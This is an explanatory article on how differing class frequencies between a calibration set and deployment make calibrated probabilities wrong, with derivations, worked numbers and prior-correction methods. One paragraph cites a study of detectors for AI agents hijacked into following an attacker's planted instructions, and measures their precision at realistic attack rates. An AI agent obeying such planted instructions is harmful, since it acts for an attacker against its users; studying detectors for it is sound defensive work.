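# Label-shift error in confidence calibration: when the calibration set and deployment have different class frequencies

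## Calibration sets, class frequencies and label shift

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Most classifiers give each input a score, and confidence calibration turns these scores into probabilities. Developers do this with a calibration set, a group of labelled examples held out from training that show how often each score goes with each class. The probabilities therefore depend on how common each class is in the calibration set. If the classes occur at different rates in deployment, the probabilities are wrong even if the calibration was perfect, which is called label-shift error.

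Suppose a vendor calibrates a detector of AI-written text on equal numbers of human and AI essays, and a teacher then uses it in a class where few students hand in AI essays. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) works through a simple version with invented numbers, in which the detector flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays, half of them by AI, it flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, so 95% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If only 1% of the 10,000 essays are by AI, the same detector flags about 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If the vendor had labelled every flag "95% likely to be AI", the label would have been correct for the balanced collection and badly wrong for the classroom.

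### What a calibrated probability is

A predicted probability is calibrated when it matches a frequency. Of all the inputs that get a probability of 0.8 for the positive class, 80% should be positive, and likewise for every other value:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat p(X)=s)=s \quad \text{for every } s$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is its true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and $\hat p(X)$ is the predicted probability. The left-hand side is a frequency in some population, so a classifier can be calibrated for one population and miscalibrated for another.

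The running example is a detector with only two scores. It outputs "high" for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and "low" for the rest. Its calibration set has 1,000 examples, half of them positive, so 400 positives and 100 negatives get "high", while 100 positives and 400 negatives get "low". Since 80% of the "high" examples and 20% of the "low" examples are positive, the developer assigns a probability of 0.8 to "high" and 0.2 to "low". These probabilities are perfectly calibrated for a population that is half positive. The developer then deploys the detector where 5% of cases are positive. It still outputs "high" for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, but 0.8 is now much too large a probability for "high".

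A reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration, groups predictions into bins of similar probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average predicted probability. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. The two-score detector has two points, which lie on the diagonal for its calibration set and fall below it in deployment.

A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarised it in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each bin by its size:

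$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{obs}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The $n$ predictions are divided into $M$ bins. Bin $B_m$ contains $|B_m|$ predictions, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average predicted probability, and $\mathrm{obs}(B_m)$ is how often the predicted event happened. In class-probability ECE, the event is that the example belongs to a fixed class, such as "positive". In top-label ECE, which Guo and colleagues used, the event is that the class the model ranked first is correct, so $\mathrm{obs}(B_m)$ is the accuracy within the bin.

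*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) computes a top-label ECE for nine predictions of "cat", "dog" or "toad", using five bins. The three most confident predictions have an average confidence of 0.87 and include one mistake, so their bin has a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy, with a weight of 3/9. The other two occupied bins have gaps of about 0.06 and 0.045, with weights of 4/9 and 2/9. The weighted gaps sum to an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.18, so an ECE means little if the binning isn't reported.

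The choice between top-label ECE and class-probability ECE matters even for the two-score detector. A "low" score gives the positive class a probability of 0.2, so the predicted class is "negative", with confidence 0.8. Top-label ECE therefore puts "high" and "low" scores in the same bin at 0.8, while class-probability ECE puts them in separate bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

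$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

On its calibration set, the two-score detector has a Brier score of 0.16. A detector that always outputs 0.5 would score 0.25 there, although both have an ECE of zero. The Brier score therefore measures how well a detector separates the classes as well as how well it is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that it is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true frequencies minimise it.

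### How scores become probabilities

Four methods do most of the work in practice.

- **Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve to the scores. It multiplies each score $z$ by a slope, adds a constant, and outputs $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1.
- **Temperature scaling** divides the scores of all classes by one number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. This makes the model more or less confident but never changes which class comes first.
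- **Histogram binning** cuts the range of scores into bins. Every new input in a bin gets the share of positives that the calibration set had in that bin.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It chooses both the edges and the heights of the steps to minimise the squared error.

Histogram binning outputs the share of positives among the calibration examples in each bin, so adding negatives to the calibration set lowers the output of every bin they fall into. In isotonic regression, the class frequencies affect the heights of the steps, and in Platt scaling they affect the constant $b$. Temperature scaling has no constant to adjust, so it largely preserves the class frequencies that the model learned in training. Guo and colleagues assume in their comparison of these methods that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same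 distribution, an assumption that label shift violates.

### Label shift and the changes that resemble it

The source is the distribution that the calibration set comes from, and the target is the distribution that the classifier meets in deployment. Write $p$ for probabilities in the source and $q$ for probabilities in the target, so that $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the frequencies of class $y$. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, define two kinds of change side by side:

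| | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | class frequencies: $q(y)\neq p(y)$ | inputs within each class: $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$ |
| Covariate shift | inputs: $q(x)\neq p(x)$ | labels given inputs: $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ |

If a classifier output the exact probability of each class for every possible input, its probabilities would remain correct under covariate shift, which does not change the probability of a label given an input. They would be wrong under label shift because that probability does change.

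The class weight $w(y)=q(y)/p(y)$ measures how much more or less common a class is in the target than in the source. For the two-score detector, it is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for positives and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for negatives. The ratio is defined only if every class in the target also occurs in the source.

Medical diagnosis is the standard case where label shift is plausible, because diseases cause symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise a lot, while people with pneumonia cough about as often as before. The label-shift assumption could fail, for instance if the epidemic brought a strain with different symptoms, but the direction of causation gives a reason to expect it to hold roughly.

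That reason no longer holds when the inputs cause the label. Suppose a model that predicts heart attacks over the next ten years from age and blood pressure is moved to an older population. Heart attacks become more common because the inputs have changed, and the people who have them are older too. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They assume label shift where observed features reflect an underlying condition, and set aside problems where the features lead to the outcome, in which the label is often the time until some event.

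The examples within a class can also change in appearance, and then neither definition fits. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), a method of balancing data, causes such a change by design because it creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. Random undersampling, which drops examples of the common class, changes only the class frequencies. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the standard formula for a change in class frequencies repaired models trained on undersampled data but did not work for SMOTE.

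A new group of users can have the same effect. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. The "human-written" class now contained different writing, and a change in the share of AI essays could not explain that. Those detectors are old now, but the mechanism is general.

A class can have the same name in two datasets but a different meaning. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one language model with separate outputs for three emotion datasets and ran all the outputs on the same texts. The "fear" output for one dataset flagged 70.8% of 2,765 texts, while the output for another flagged 7.6%. Yet the two ranked the texts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, which is what a difference in class frequencies would produce. Over 30 such comparisons, a correction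 computed only from the label frequencies of the training sets halved the average disagreement, from 0.193 to 0.096. Two of the "surprise" outputs, however, had a rank correlation of only 0.33. They differed on which texts express surprise, and adjusting for class frequencies cannot correct that difference.

Changes in class frequencies and changes in the inputs are hard to distinguish using only a classifier's outputs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a change in image characteristics, such as one caused by a new scanner, can move the outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

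### Where the mismatch comes from

Developers often create label shift on purpose. When one class is rare, a classifier can reach high accuracy by never predicting it, so developers balance the data. Flores and colleagues note that many medical scores come from training data whose classes are deliberately more balanced than those in the patient population. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested the practice on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, where the outcome occurred in 1.85% to 35% of cases. They balanced the training data at a one-to-one ratio and left the test data unchanged. The models got no better at ranking patients by risk, and their Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

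Those experiments changed the training set, not the calibration set. Balancing the training data distorts the final probabilities only if nobody recalibrates the model afterwards on data with realistic class frequencies. Liu found that Platt scaling on held-out data cut the average ECE of SMOTE-trained models from 0.061 to 0.021, lower than the 0.052 of models trained without resampling. Recalibrating does not help if the calibration set is also balanced, because it fits the probabilities to the wrong frequencies again.

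Datasets of rare events tend to contain a higher proportion of them than occurs in practice, because the rare cases are the ones worth collecting. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for software that looks for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that patients have checked regularly. An older public dataset has 100 images with early cancer and 100 without, but the expected ratio in routine checks is about one to 100. Even the paper's own challenge, which was designed to be realistic, has several class frequencies. Early cancer appears in 5% of the training images and 12% of the raw test images, and the organisers resampled the test images to one in about 100 for scoring. Calibrating on each of these datasets would assign a different probability to the same score.

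Benchmarks are another source. Test sets for hallucination detectors, which look for made-up content in language model output, are often half positive. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies temperature scaling to a detector for HaluEval, one such benchmark, and acknowledges that real-world data is skewed. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), 96% of the examples in one training set, PsiloQA, contain a hallucination, and the detector trained on it predicts too many hallucinations on question-answering data where they are less common.

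Class frequencies can also change after a model has been calibrated correctly. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier built in August from data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The true rate is probably higher, because the classifier favours "no pneumonia" in doubtful cases, which was right in August. Frequencies can also change more quickly. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that sends a customer's message to a human whenever its model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints, but the bank is still using the same model and threshold.

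Finally, class frequencies can change when a classifier moves to a new hospital, country or group of users. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, list geography among the common causes of prevalence shifts in medicine, along with season and how researchers select their samples. They also found that, of 53 publications from 2020 to early 2023 that used any of the datasets in their study, one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

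### When the class is "the answer is correct"

For language models, calibration usually concerns whether an answer is correct. Of the answers that a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The positive class is then "the answer is correct", and its frequency is the model's accuracy. A confidence score calibrated on questions that the model mostly gets right can be far too high on questions that it mostly gets wrong.

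The same applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) is about predictors that estimate, partway through a task, whether the agent will succeed. The class is "the agent succeeds" and its frequency is the agent's success rate, which can change when someone applies the predictor to a different agent.

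Top-label ECE treats every classifier this way, since it counts each prediction only as right or wrong. But label shift in the original classes is generally not label shift in correctness, because it changes the mix of classes among the inputs that the classifier gets right.

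## How a change in class frequencies makes calibrated probabilities wrong

How likely a case is to be positive depends on its score and on how common positives are. Bayes' rule separates these two influences most clearly in terms of odds. The odds of an event with probability $P$ are $P/(1-P)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. For a score $s$ in the source,

$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1\mid s)}{p(0\mid s)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{p(s\mid 1)}{p(s\mid 0)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{p(1)}{p(0)}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

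The likelihood ratio compares how often positives and negatives get this score. Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, and so do their scores. The likelihood ratio is therefore the same in the target as in the source, and only the prior odds change.

For two classes, let $p$ and $q$ on their own stand for the frequency of positives in the source and in the target. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $\operatorname{logit}(P)=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ for the log-odds,

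$$\operatorname{logit} q(1\mid s)=\operatorname{logit} p(1\mid s)+\operatorname{logit}(q)-\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

Label shift therefore adds the same constant to the true log-odds of every case. A classifier calibrated on the source still outputs the old log-odds, so they are all off by that constant. With more than two classes, each class has its own weight.

In the two-score detector, "high" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. When half of all cases are positive, the prior odds are 1, the posterior odds are 4, and the probability is 0.8. When 5% are positive, the prior odds are 1/19, the posterior odds are 4/19, and the probability is 0.174. The same move from 50% to 5% positives affects other probabilities as follows:

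| Likelihood ratio | Probability at 50% positives | True probability at 5% positives | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.174 | 0.626 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.839 | 0.151 |

The shift in log-odds is the same in every row (about −2.94), but the error in probability varies a lot. It is largest for a predicted probability of about 0.81, because the true probability is then about 0.19, equally far below one half. The "high" score of the two-score detector is almost exactly at this point. Predictions close to 0 or 1 are affected less.

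A prediction of 0.95 becomes a probability of 0.5. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives the minimum likelihood ratio for a flag to be right at least half the time. It is $(1-q)/q$, where $q$ is the share of cases that are positive, so it is 19 when 5% of cases are positive and 99 when 1% are. The paper is about tools that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be rearrested for violence before trial, which happens in 2% to 5% of cases. Published evaluations suggest that a "high risk" flag from these tools has a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 6. Even with a ratio of 6 and a rearrest rate of 5%, about three in four flags are wrong.

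The constant can also differ between groups of people, if positives become more common in one group and less common in another. An unchanged classifier that was equally well calibrated for both groups can then become too confident for one and not confident enough for the other. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compared several training methods under changes in class frequencies and found that the difference between the groups' average prediction errors grew for every method.

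### How large the error is on average

For two classes, a short formula gives the class-probability ECE that label shift causes. Suppose that the score $s$ is itself a probability, perfectly calibrated in the source. If positives are rarer in the target, the constant is negative and every prediction strictly between 0 and 1 is too high. If positives are more common, every prediction is too low. All the errors have the same sign, so none cancel, and the average gap between prediction and frequency equals the gap between their averages:

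$$\mathrm{ECE}=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]-q\,\bigr|$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is the mean prediction in the target. To find it, let $\mu_1$ be the mean score of positives and $\mu_0$ the mean score of negatives, neither of which changes under label shift. The mean prediction is $p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_0$ in the source and $q\mu_1+(1-q)\mu_0$ in the target. The first of these equals $p$, because the score is calibrated there. Subtracting it from the second gives

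$$\mathbb{E}_q[s]-p=(q-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the separation. When the frequency of positives moves from $p$ to $q$, the mean prediction moves in the same direction, because the classifier now sees a different mix of cases. But it covers only part of the distance, and the separation is the fraction it covers. The rest is the error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=|q-p|\times(1-\text{separation})$$

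For the two-score detector, positives have a mean score of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ and negatives have a mean score of 0.32, so the separation is 0.36. The formula gives $0.45\times0.64=0.288$. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since the mean prediction in deployment is $0.05\times0.68+0.95\times0.32=0.338$, which is 0.288 above the true frequency of 0.05.

If a classifier gives every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, the separation is 1 and label shift causes no error. If the score carries no information about the class, a calibrated classifier outputs $p$ for every example, and the error is $|q-p|$. All other classifiers are in between, and the same shift causes less error when the separation is greater.

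Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, calls the separation the coefficient of discrimination and connects it to the Brier score. For a calibrated score, the separation is the variance of the predictions divided by $p(1-p)$, and the Brier score is $p(1-p)$ minus that variance, so $1-\text{separation}$ is the source Brier score divided by $p(1-p)$. The two-score detector has a Brier score of 0.16 on its calibration set, so $1-\text{separation}$ is again $0.16/0.25 = 0.64$. A developer who knows the Brier score and class frequencies of a well-calibrated model can calculate the ECE for any deployment frequency before deployment.

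All the gaps have the same sign, so merging bins cannot cancel any of them, and this part of the error does not depend on the number of bins, apart from sampling noise. An example in *Prevalence adjustment*, a page in the documentation of the calibration package calzone, confirms this. The example takes simulated scores that are calibrated for about 50% positives and drops half of the positives, which leaves 33%. The scores come from a beta distribution with a separation of 0.5, so the formula predicts an ECE of about $0.17\times0.5=0.085$. The measured value was 0.084, and an estimate from a fitted curve, without bins, matched it to eight decimal places. Top-label ECE on the same data was only 0.014, because it mixes overconfident and underconfident predictions.

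The size of the error depends on the direction of the shift, because the separation depends on the class frequencies of the calibration set. If the developer had calibrated the two-score detector at 5% positives, "high" would mean 0.174 and "low" 0.013, and the separation would be only about 0.10. Deploying this version at 50% positives gives an ECE of 0.407, compared with 0.288 for a detector calibrated at 50% and deployed at 5%. A model calibrated when a disease is rare can therefore be further off during an epidemic than one calibrated during an epidemic would be after it ends.

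ECE can also understate the problem when positives are rare in both the calibration set and deployment. Suppose the version calibrated at 5% positives moves to a population with 1% positives. The ECE is 0.036, which many developers would accept, but the true probability for "high" is now 0.039, so the stated 0.174 is more than four times the true value. For decisions about rare events, such as whether to investigate an alarm, that ratio can matter more than the absolute gap.

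Real scores are never perfectly calibrated, even in the source. But if their average in the source equals $p$, their average in the target still differs from $q$ by exactly $|q-p|\times(1-\text{separation})$. The ECE in the target is at least this large.

Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, measured how the error grows in models that predict from health records whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. They trained the models on three hospital systems, applied them to a fourth, and resampled the fourth system's patients to vary the rate of resistance without changing the scores within each class. When 40% of infections were resistant, the median ECE was 0.20. Adding the constant $\operatorname{logit}(q)-\operatorname{logit}(p)$ to every log-odds reduced it to 0.06. The remaining 0.06 must have other causes, such as differences between the patients of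 the four systems.

### What stays the same and what changes

The true positive rate (the share of positives that a classifier flags) depends only on positives, and the false positive rate depends only on negatives. Changing the mix of the two classes therefore changes neither rate at any fixed score cutoff. The AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, also stays the same. It equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half. For the two-score detector, the AUROC is 0.8 whether 50% or 5% of cases are positive.

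Correcting the probabilities doesn't change the AUROC either, since adding a constant to every log-odds keeps all cases in the same order. Tasche (2025) concludes from this in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that if the AUROC differs between source and target, the change cannot be label shift alone. An unchanged AUROC is weaker evidence for label shift, because other changes can leave it the same by coincidence.

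*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) simulates a diagnostic task in which a disease affects 20% of people in screening, a third at a general practitioner and half in hospital. Patients with and without the disease have measurements from two overlapping bell curves. Models trained in one setting ranked patients equally well in the others but were miscalibrated there. A model trained in screening underestimates every hospital patient's log-odds of disease by about 1.39. In a prognostic task, where the patients' characteristics changed but the risk given those characteristics did not, calibration held and the AUROC changed.

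A developer who monitors only the AUROC will therefore never notice label shift. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, does change:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\,\mathrm{TPR}}{q\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a detector that only flags cases or lets them pass, like the essay detector in the previous section, precision is also the calibrated probability that a flagged case is positive.

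In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) calculated precision at realistic attack frequencies for detectors of AI agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions. They also audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. None varied the share of attacks or anomalies, which ranged from 16% to 86% in the test sets that mixed both classes. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. These numbers imply a likelihood ratio of about 4, like that of "high" in the two-score detector. With that ratio, about 80% of alarms would be correct if half of the sessions were attacks.

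At the same 2% attack rate, precision also varied between 0.039 and 0.117 depending on the share of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. This variation is not label shift, because the makeup of the negative class changed. The formula's result is only as accurate as the false positive rate put into it, and the negatives in a benchmark may be easier or harder to classify than those in deployment.

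A change in class frequencies can reverse which of two detectors is more useful. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a single detector of AI-generated images had a precision of 0.565 when 1% of images were AI-generated. An ensemble of several detectors had a precision of only 0.128, with a false positive rate 9.4 times as high. If half the images were AI-generated, the same error rates would give precisions of about 0.99 and 0.94, and the ensemble could easily look like the better choice because its true positive rate was slightly higher.

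A fixed confidence threshold also no longer corresponds to the same accuracy. In the example of the bank with the 90% threshold, suppose the model only has to decide whether a message is a complaint, and it gives a message a 10% probability of being one when 10% of all messages are complaints. That message has a likelihood ratio of 1, so after the outage, when 40% of messages are complaints, its true probability of being a complaint is 40%. The model still gives 90% confidence that it is not a complaint, but the correct figure is 60%. Messages that the model classifies as complaints with 90% confidence, however, are now complaints 98% of the time.

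To keep the same meaning, the threshold has to move by the constant in the opposite direction. Flores and colleagues derive such a cutoff for when false alarms and missed cases are not equally harmful. If they are equally harmful, the best rule is to flag cases whose true probability is above 0.5. After a move from 50% to 5% positives, this means flagging only scores above 0.95. The two-score detector never outputs more than 0.8, so it should flag no cases. It would then be wrong for 5% of cases, while flagging every "high" would be wrong for 20%.

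### A detector whose precision did not transfer

It is rarely possible to check precision after a detector has moved to a new population, because nobody has labelled the new cases. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a setting where they could. Their detector searches prices of stock-index futures for sudden moves caused by official economic announcements. Public calendars record when the announcements took place, so each detection is known to be real or false. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate dates. The error rates in this table follow from their counts:

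| Pool | Candidates | Positives | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank meetings | 140 | 100% | 0.90 | no negatives | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.183 |

Validating the detector on the first two pools would give an average precision of 0.955. On the third pool, precision was 0.183, so more than four in five detections were false. The precision predicted from Bayes' rule for that pool was 0.177.

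That close match is less impressive than it looks because Huang and colleagues based their prediction on the third pool's own true positive rate and a theoretical false positive rate of 0.361. They therefore tested the formula without forecasting from the first two pools. Every date in the first pool was a real announcement, so its precision had to be 1 and it gave no information about false alarms.

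Using only the first Fridays gives a fairer forecast. The detector made 111 true and 11 false detections on those days, so the odds that a detection was true were about 10.1. The prior odds were about 4.6, so the likelihood ratio of a detection was only 2.2. Multiplying this ratio by the third pool's prior odds of 0.117 gives a predicted precision of about 0.21. This estimate is based on only 36 negatives, but it is far closer to 0.183 than 0.955 is.

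A programming error caused the high false positive rate. The detector compared price moves over two minutes with the typical variation over one second, without adjusting for the difference in time, so it accepted about a third of ordinary periods. In a simulation with 2% positives, the faulty version had a precision of 0.053, while a version with the adjustment and a threshold meant to be about equally strict had 0.882. The error was very hard to notice where most candidates were real, because precision stays high when there are few negatives, even if the detector accepts a large share of them.

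### Why more calibration on the source does not help

Collecting more calibration data reduces random error but not the systematic error caused by label shift. The two-score detector has 500 calibration examples with a "high" score, so the estimated probability of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.018. With a calibration set 100 times as large, the standard error is about 0.002. In both cases, the estimate is too high by 0.626 in deployment, because the calibration data come from a population with different class frequencies.

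Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate the error in a case where the source probabilities are exact. They drew two-dimensional inputs for two classes from two overlapping Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, with equal class frequencies in the source and 80% positives in the target. Instead of estimating probabilities from data, they computed the exact source probability for each point, which is what unlimited calibration data would give. If these probabilities were calibrated in the target, about half of the points with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 would be positive. By the odds identity, the true target probabilities for these points are between 0.73 and 0.86, and in the paper's plot positives clearly outnumber negatives among them.

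Recalibration can't make the flags themselves more accurate either. Pollanen proves that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the likelihood ratio at every threshold unchanged. Correcting the two-score detector for deployment replaces 0.8 with the correct probability, 0.174, but about 83% of the cases with a "high" score are negative with or without the correction.

Temperature scaling also cannot change which class ranks first, so it cannot move a prediction across 0.5. The two-score detector has log-odds of 1.39 for "high" and −1.39 for "low". In deployment these should be −1.56 and −4.33, but dividing 1.39 by a positive temperature $T$ never gives a negative number. Even fitting $T$ on labelled deployment data would not help. The detector's top-ranked class is correct in 80% of cases in deployment, as in the source, so the best-fitting temperature is exactly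 1 and "high" keeps its probability of 0.8.

Temperature scaling can get the class frequencies wrong even without label shift. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, applied it to classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. On held-out images from the same distribution as the calibration set, the average predicted probabilities of the classes did not match the true proportions. Adding a separate constant for each class made the mismatch significantly smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets out both versions:

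$$\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\exp(z_i/T+b_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T+b_j)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $b_i$ is its added constant. With two classes, the second version is the same as Platt scaling. The added constants could correct for a change in class frequencies, but fitting them on the source gives the constants for the source. Fitting Platt scaling by maximum likelihood makes the average predicted probability equal to the share of positives in the calibration set, so if half of the calibration examples are positive, the fitted $b$ gives an average of 0.5. The constant needed in deployment depends on $q$, and the calibration set contains no information about $q$.

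## Correcting probabilities when the deployment frequencies are known

The calibration set contains no information about the target's class frequencies, but other records often do. A hospital laboratory may know how many infections resist an antibiotic, and a public health agency may know how common a disease is. A developer who knows these frequencies can correct every prediction without retraining the model. The method, prior correction, multiplies the predicted probability of each class by its class weight $w(y)=q(y)/p(y)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

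$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{k} w(k)\,p(k\mid x)}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. In the source, $p(x\mid y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)/p(y)$, and the same holds in the target with $q$ in place of $p$. Under label shift, $p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y)$, so $q(y\mid x)=w(y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x)/q(x)$. The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is unknown, but it is the same for every class, so the rescaling cancels it.

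Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an input the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Class | Source frequency | Target frequency | Class weight | Prediction | Weight × prediction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The predicted class changes from A to B, even though B is no more common than before. With two classes, the formula is the intercept shift from the previous section, and it turns the two-score detector's 0.8 into 0.174.

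Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the formula for any number of classes and called it well known. Elkan (2001) had proved the two-class version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Tasche notes that statisticians knew a special case for logistic regression by 1979. Elkan also concluded that if the deployment frequency is unknown when a classifier is trained, it is reasonable to train on equal numbers of positives and negatives and apply the real frequency later.

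The formula requires the source examples to be a random sample within each class. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend such sampling for rare events like wars. Their dataset has 303,814 observations, each of a pair of countries in a given year, and in 1,042 of them the pair was at war. Since a full list of wars is easy to get, researchers could collect all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, then correct the frequencies afterwards. This would cut data collection costs by up to 99%.

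King and Zeng give an example of a problem with a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the sample in having sought care and found the right specialist. Many people with undiagnosed liver cancer have done neither, so the positives in the study do not represent positives in the population, and changing the class frequencies cannot correct this.

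The source frequencies in the formula must also be the ones the probabilities reflect. If a developer trains a model on balanced data and then recalibrates it with Platt scaling on data with 10% positives, the outputs reflect the 10% frequency. Correcting from 50% to a target of 5% would make all the predicted odds one-ninth of their correct value.

### Three ways to apply the same frequencies

Correcting a model's outputs requires only its predicted probabilities and the class frequencies in the calibration set and in deployment, so it also works for a model bought from someone else.

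A developer who still has the calibration set can instead refit the calibrator, weighting each example by the $w(y)$ of its class. In the two-score detector, the 400 positives with a "high" score count as 40 and the 100 negatives count as 190. The new probability for "high" is 40/230, or 0.174, the same as before. The two methods always agree for histogram binning if the bins stay fixed. They also agree for isotonic regression, because the weights change the heights of the steps but not their order, so the algorithm merges the same steps.

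With Platt scaling, refitting on the weighted calibration set gives the same result as correcting the outputs only if a logistic curve describes the scores well. Otherwise, the weighted fit follows the data more closely at the scores that are common in the target, which can be an advantage. With temperature scaling, refitting doesn't work for the two-score detector, because the weighted calibration set approximates the target, where the detector's best temperature is still 1. Correcting the outputs after temperature scaling avoids this problem.

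The third option is to report a likelihood ratio and let each user add a local frequency. The vendor of the two-score detector would publish a ratio of 4 for "high" and 1/4 for "low". Each user multiplies the ratio by the local prior odds and converts the resulting odds to a probability, which for "high" and 5% positives is again 0.174. With more than two classes, the vendor reports $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$ for each class, which in the example above gives 1.2, 1 and 0.5. The user multiplies these by the local class frequencies and rescales. The arithmetic is the same as for correcting the outputs, but the vendor does not need to know where the detector will be used, and the published numbers stay valid when class frequencies change. The drawback is that a user who skips the last step has no probability, and may mistake a high ratio for a high probability.

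### When the source probabilities are poor

Prior correction adds the right constant to the model's log-odds, so any error in them remains. Suppose the two-score detector were overconfident and output 0.95 for "high" and 0.05 for "low", when the true source probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Correcting for 5% positives turns 0.95 into 0.5, but the true probability is 0.174. The odds for "high" are too high by a factor of 4.75 both before and after the correction, but the error in probability grows from 0.15 in the source to 0.33 in the target.

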